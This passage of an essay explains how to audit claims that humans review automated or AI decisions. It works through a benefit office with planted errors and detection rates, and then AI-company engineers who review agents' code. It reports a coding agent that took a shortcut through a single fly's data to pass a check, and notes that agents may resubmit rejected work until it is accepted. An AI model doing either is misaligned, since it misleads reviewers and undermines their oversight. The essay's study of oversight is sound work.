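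Organisations can also believe they meet the legal test when they don't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Most thought the tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the evidence indicated that many decisions were in practice solely automated. In one case study, the tool marked applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone but concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even though the manager reviewed the greens properly.

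Three years after the Amsterdam rulings, Uber is in another such dispute. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it almost €825 million, partly for unlawful automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that the company says its policies include human reviews. A policy is evidence of work-as-prescribed, so an audit also has to examine what the reviewers actually do.

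### Writing down the claim

The benefit office tells the public that an officer reviews every decision. An auditor can't test this until the office explains what a review consists of and what it should achieve. After some discussion, the managers might agree to a more precise version with three parts:

- Before any decision goes out, an officer compares the draft with the claimant's records.
- Officers correct at least 80% of wrong drafts.
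- The claimant receives the corrected decision.

The auditor and the managers also need to agree on what makes a draft wrong. A misspelt name probably doesn't count, but a correct award with a misleading explanation might. They should settle this before anyone sees a result, because managers whose office does badly will be tempted to reclassify its misses as trivial. The auditor should also ask the managers to predict the results, such as how often officers open the tax record. The predictions record work-as-imagined, and they are needed because people tend to misremember what they expected once they know the answer.

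Some claims of human oversight are too vague for an audit to disprove. When OpenAI introduced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote this as an example of how companies present the user as the safeguard. They argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. An auditor could confirm that the button works without learning whether users notice problems.

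The benefit office's claim would fail at this first step if the managers could not say who reviews what. It would also fail as a claim of oversight if they would say only that officers *can* review drafts.

### The time budget and the interviews

Next, the auditor works out how long the promised review takes. A full check in the benefit office takes nine minutes, but officers have only three, so the first part of the claim is false.

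The audit could end here, but the managers might make the narrower claim that officers pick out the drafts most likely to be wrong and still correct 80% of the errors. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the drafts that nobody properly reviewed would count as automated decisions. But selective checking might still protect claimants well, so the narrower claim is worth testing.

The auditor then interviews the officers in confidence. The interviewer should come from outside the office, and managers should not receive recordings or transcripts. The office's 12,000 drafts a month are the work of about five officers, so a manager could identify someone from a turn of phrase. The auditor should report only what several officers said and avoid distinctive quotations.

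Questions about recent events are harder to answer by reciting the rules. The interviewer can ask each officer about the last draft they sent back and what happened to it, or the last one they signed without opening the records. The interviewer can also ask what managers say when the number of overrides rises, because workers in Allegheny County felt pressured by such discussions.

The narrower claim would fail if officers independently said that they could not change a draft, or that they got into trouble whenever they did. It would also be in serious doubt if they said they chose the shortest files to check. Reassuring answers would count for less, since officers have reason to give them, so the auditor would compare those answers with the shifts and the log.

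### Shifts and records

Before the office tells anyone about the audit, the auditor should obtain the log for the previous few months. It shows how officers worked when they had no reason to impress an auditor.

Five officers, each working 20 days a month, work 100 shifts in total. The auditor might choose five of these at random and watch each from beginning to end, which would cover about 600 drafts. If managers choose the days, the auditor may see only experienced officers on quiet mornings. Watching whole shifts matters because the 90th draft of the day may get less attention than the tenth.

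If officers skipped the records even in front of an observer, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The auditor should also record when each letter is sent. If the software sends a decision letter at noon and the officer reads it at two, the review comes too late to count under the UK guidance, however thorough it is.

The auditor can then use the log to check how typical the observed shifts were. Suppose officers say they nearly always open the tax record when a claim depends on income. The auditor sees them do it for 80% of such drafts, but the log shows that they did it for 30% in the months before the audit. The 30% is the best estimate of ordinary practice. The 80% is still useful because it suggests that the officers know what to do and that something other than ignorance normally stops them.

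Records alone can disprove the claim. The log might show that the system is set to send out small awards without involving an officer, or that officers sign most drafts faster than anyone could read them. If the office did not log which documents officers opened, the auditor can't conclude that they opened none, but should report that the office has not supported its claim. The Amsterdam court treated Uber similarly when the company produced no examples of its staff's reviews.

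New legal duties will help only a little. Article 26 will require organisations to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, but a log may contain the AI's outputs and no record of what the officer read. A ticked box marked "reviewed by officer" wouldn't fill that gap, because officers can tick it without reading anything.

### Sixty planted errors

In the month of the audit, the auditor plants 60 errors among the office's 12,000 drafts, using the precautions described for live tests. The officers catch 21, a detection rate of 35%. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 48%, and even its upper end is far below the 80% the office claimed. The officers would have needed to catch at least 54 of the 60 to show that their rate was above 80%.

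The auditor can now estimate how many real errors reach claimants. According to the log, officers overrode 240 of the 12,000 real drafts, or 2%. The auditor has someone recheck all 240 and finds that 57 were correct before the officer changed them. That is about 0.5% of all correct drafts.

The override rate *r* depends on the AI's error rate *e*, the detection rate *h* and the false override rate *f*. Rearranging the formula for *r* gives the error rate:

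*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*) = (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.35 − 0.005) = 0.043, or 4.3%

Officers miss 65% of these errors, so the share of all decisions that are wrong and still pass review is

*e*(1 − *h*) = 0.043 × 0.65 = 0.028, or 2.8%

In a month, the AI gets about 522 drafts wrong. Officers correct 183 of these and let 339 through. The office could truthfully announce that its officers had corrected 183 mistakes without mentioning the 339 they missed. Officers also introduce 57 mistakes by overriding correct drafts. If every missed or introduced mistake leads to a wrong decision, the total is 396, compared with 522 if the office had sent out every draft unread. The officers' work therefore reduces wrong decisions by about a quarter.

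The uncertainty about the detection rate carries over into these estimates:

| Detection rate | AI error rate | Errors that pass review | Number per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 582 |
| 35% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 339 |
| 48% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 197 |

The share of decisions that are errors and pass review also depends on the false override rate. It would be about 1.9% if that rate were 1% and 3.7% if it were zero.

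The calculation depends mainly on officers catching real errors as often as planted ones, so the planted errors must match the AI's own mistakes in difficulty and mix of types. The other figures must come from the same period and use the same definition of an error, and the auditor must exclude the planted drafts from the override rate. The people who recheck the overrides must also be right about which drafts were correct.

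Rechecking a random sample of approved drafts tests the main assumption, that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the estimate is right, about nine of every 300 approved drafts are wrong. If a recheck of 300 found 20 wrong drafts, the planted errors were probably easier to catch than the real ones, and the true detection rate would be lower than 35%. The auditor should report both estimates.

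### Following an override to the claimant

An officer can catch an error and still fail to change what happens. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use ideas from the theory of computation to define when a person's input matters. They model the whole process as a program that sometimes sends a question to a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of outcomes, not counting the option to stop the program.

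Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human involvement in an automated process. In trivial monitoring, the person has no real questions to answer and can only let the process run or halt it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or refuse. In an endpoint action, the person answers a single real question that settles the result, such as which of several routes to take. In an involved interaction, the person answers more than one question and the program keeps working with the answers, as when the driver and the planner work out the route step by step. They argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act oversimplify these differences.

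The benefit officers nominally have an endpoint action, because they can change a draft before it goes out. But if "return" sends the draft back to the AI, and the AI produces the same refusal, an officer who returns a draft delays a wrong decision without correcting it. The auditor can look for such problems by running one draft through a copy of the system three times, with the officer signing it once, changing it once and returning it once, and comparing the resulting letters.

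A test copy may not behave like the live system, so the auditor should also follow a sample of real overrides through to the claimant's letter and payment. Chiodo and colleagues note that it is hard to rule out a machine that ignores the answers people give. In the office, a correction could be lost just because the software had prepared the payment file before the officer made the change. If one correction in ten got lost this way, about 18 more wrong decisions would reach claimants each month.

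The third part of the office's claim would be false if corrected decisions regularly failed to reach claimants. If the managers also say that the AI learns from its overseers, the auditor should check whether mistakes that officers repeatedly correct become less common.

### Repeating the audit

A claim that passes an audit may later become false, so the auditor should repeat the tests after about six months, or sooner if the office updates the AI, raises the daily target or loses experienced staff.

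Sixty planted errors are enough to reject a claimed detection rate of 80%, but too few to detect moderate drift. If officers catch 12 of 60 in the second audit, their detection rate appears to have fallen from 35% to 20%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 25%, the auditor would need about 330 planted errors in each audit. At 60 a month, each audit would take five and a half months.

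The log gives an earlier warning because it covers thousands of drafts. If officers opened the tax record for 30% of income claims in spring and 22% in autumn, the drop is very unlikely to be chance. It might still be harmless, for example if the AI had started showing the tax figures in the draft. A new round of interviews and planted errors can help explain it. The managers would have to withdraw or revise their claim if detection fell below the level they had promised, even if every officer still followed the written procedure.

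### Staff who review agents at AI companies

AI companies also say that staff review their agents' work. This could mean that an engineer reads every change before it goes live, reads only some changes, or reads another agent's summary. For Claude Code, the type of review depends on the file. A company could make its claim testable by stating which parts of the code its staff review and whether they read the code itself.

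Engineers at Anthropic don't have time to read everything their agents write, which rules out the broadest version of the claim. Even a simple task can produce a lot of text. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

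The planted errors should include correct answers that the agent reached in the wrong way. Passi and Singh did fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory whose researchers test coding agents. One agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers noticed the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

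In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. Mistakes like this would be good errors to plant in a test of expert reviewers. The laboratory's researchers were testing agents and had time to investigate, so their experience shows how hard such errors are to see, but not how often busy engineers miss them.

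An auditor at an AI company would also have to test the engineers separately from the automated reviewer. If the automated reviewer catches a planted error first, the auditor doesn't learn whether an engineer would have caught it. The auditor could take errors that the automated reviewer has already missed and put them in the engineers' normal queue, while blocking those errors from reaching the live product. When an engineer rejects one, the auditor should keep tracking that work, because an agent may resubmit it in a different form until somebody accepts it.

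Outsiders have recently gained some of the access that such an audit would need. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have employee-like access. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

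None of these terms specifically covers observing the staff who review agents' work. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to allow it, and OpenAI's assessors could ask to include it in their scope. Besides this access, an evaluator would need the review logs, permission to plant errors, and a promise that managers would not try to identify the people interviewed. The right to publish matters too, because a company is more likely to welcome a report that its engineers catch most errors than one that they catch only a third.

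Regulators may eventually ask for some of the same records. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator has asked companies about subjects including agents' security and logging to help it write the statutory code.

### Partial audits

Nobody appears to have published an audit that takes one group of overseers through all eight steps, from writing down the claim to repeating the tests, but some studies have covered parts of the process. Fussey and Murray observed police officers, examined records and compared the officers' judgments with identity checks, but did not plant errors. The airport researchers used planted errors and covert tests for hundreds of screeners, but did not observe how they worked. The ICO had a similar aim to such an audit when it compared employers' claims about recruitment with their practice, but its published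 findings do not include a detection rate.

Evidence is particularly scarce for public benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, found little research on what oversight of AI should look like in practice. They could not say which kinds of oversight work best in a benefit office or what training overseers need, so they advise agencies to monitor whatever approach they choose. Some organisations may have done thorough audits without publishing them. An unpublished audit can help an organisation improve, but it gives claimants and customers no reason to believe the organisation's claim of human oversight.

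### Objections to auditing overseers

An audit of oversight is also a form of staff surveillance, which is unpleasant and can change the behaviour being audited. For example, electronic surveillance may have discouraged Polish employment staff from overriding their profiling algorithm. The auditor can limit the harm by using existing logs, agreeing the rules with staff beforehand, and deleting the data on individuals afterwards. The office should receive results only for the whole group. With 12 planted errors per officer, individual scores would mostly reflect luck anyway.

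Group results could hide an officer who catches nothing, so the auditor could show each officer their own results privately and offer training. If an officer appears from their log never to open any records, protecting claimants may have to come before the officer's privacy. The office should tell officers this at the start, so that nobody agrees to an interview under a false impression.

Officers and managers might also stage good behaviour for the auditor. The older logs help to check for this among officers, and planted errors help because officers don't know which drafts to be careful with. Managers have other means, such as lowering the daily target for the month or moving the best people to the audited team, so the auditor should compare the number of drafts per officer and the staff list with those of earlier months. If the claim fails even under these favourable conditions, the evidence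 against it is stronger.

A more practical worry is the time an audit takes. The table estimates this for one audit of the benefit office, assuming an hour to create each planted file and 15 minutes to trace each override. It leaves out the time for analysis and writing.

| Task | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Task analysis with four officers | 28 |
| Confidential interviews with five officers | 5 |
| Observation of five shifts | 30 |
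| Creation of 60 planted errors | 60 |
| Recheck of 240 overrides and 300 approvals | 81 |
| Tracing of 50 overrides | 12.5 |
| Total | 216.5 |

This is about 3% of the time the five officers spend reviewing drafts in a year. It is also far less time than it would take to make the original claim true, because full checks of 12,000 drafts would take 1,800 hours a month and require 15 officers instead of five. An office that can't do the whole audit can start with the written claim, the time budget and the log, and may not need to go further. Agencies often adopt AI to handle large volumes of work more efficiently, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out. But they still have to pay for the people, time and training that oversight requires, and an office that left this out of its budget has overestimated its savings.

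The most serious objection to the audit is that workers could be blamed for a badly designed job. A manager who learns that officers miss 65% of errors may well conclude that the officers are careless. Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the means to prevent those failures. They say organisations should set aside time for oversight and specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result.

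The auditor could sort the 39 missed errors by cause, using Chiodo and colleagues' list of failures, which separates problems with the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. An officer may have missed a misread payslip because of fatigue, because the payslip took a minute to load, or because the queue left no time to open it. Of these, only fatigue is a failure of the person on their list, and even that may come from the workload.

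The office could test whether workload explains the missed errors by cutting it to 40 drafts a day, which allows nine minutes for each, and planting another 60 errors. The auditor would have to spread these over three months to keep them as rare as before. If detection rose from 35% to 80%, the workload was probably the main problem. If it barely moved, the office should look at the screens, the training and the incentives. Officers can still be at fault, and one who has plenty of time to read drafts but signs them unread should have to explain why.

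Besides pressing its officers to try harder, an office whose claim fails can hire enough people to carry out the reviews, or admit that some decisions are automated and give claimants the safeguards the law then requires, such as a way to contest the result. The second choice is not always open. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions of this kind only with a legal basis such as explicit consent or a law that authorises them, and the UK has stricter conditions for decisions that use health data, which many benefit claims contain. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate for the task, and they advise agencies not to use one where it isn't.
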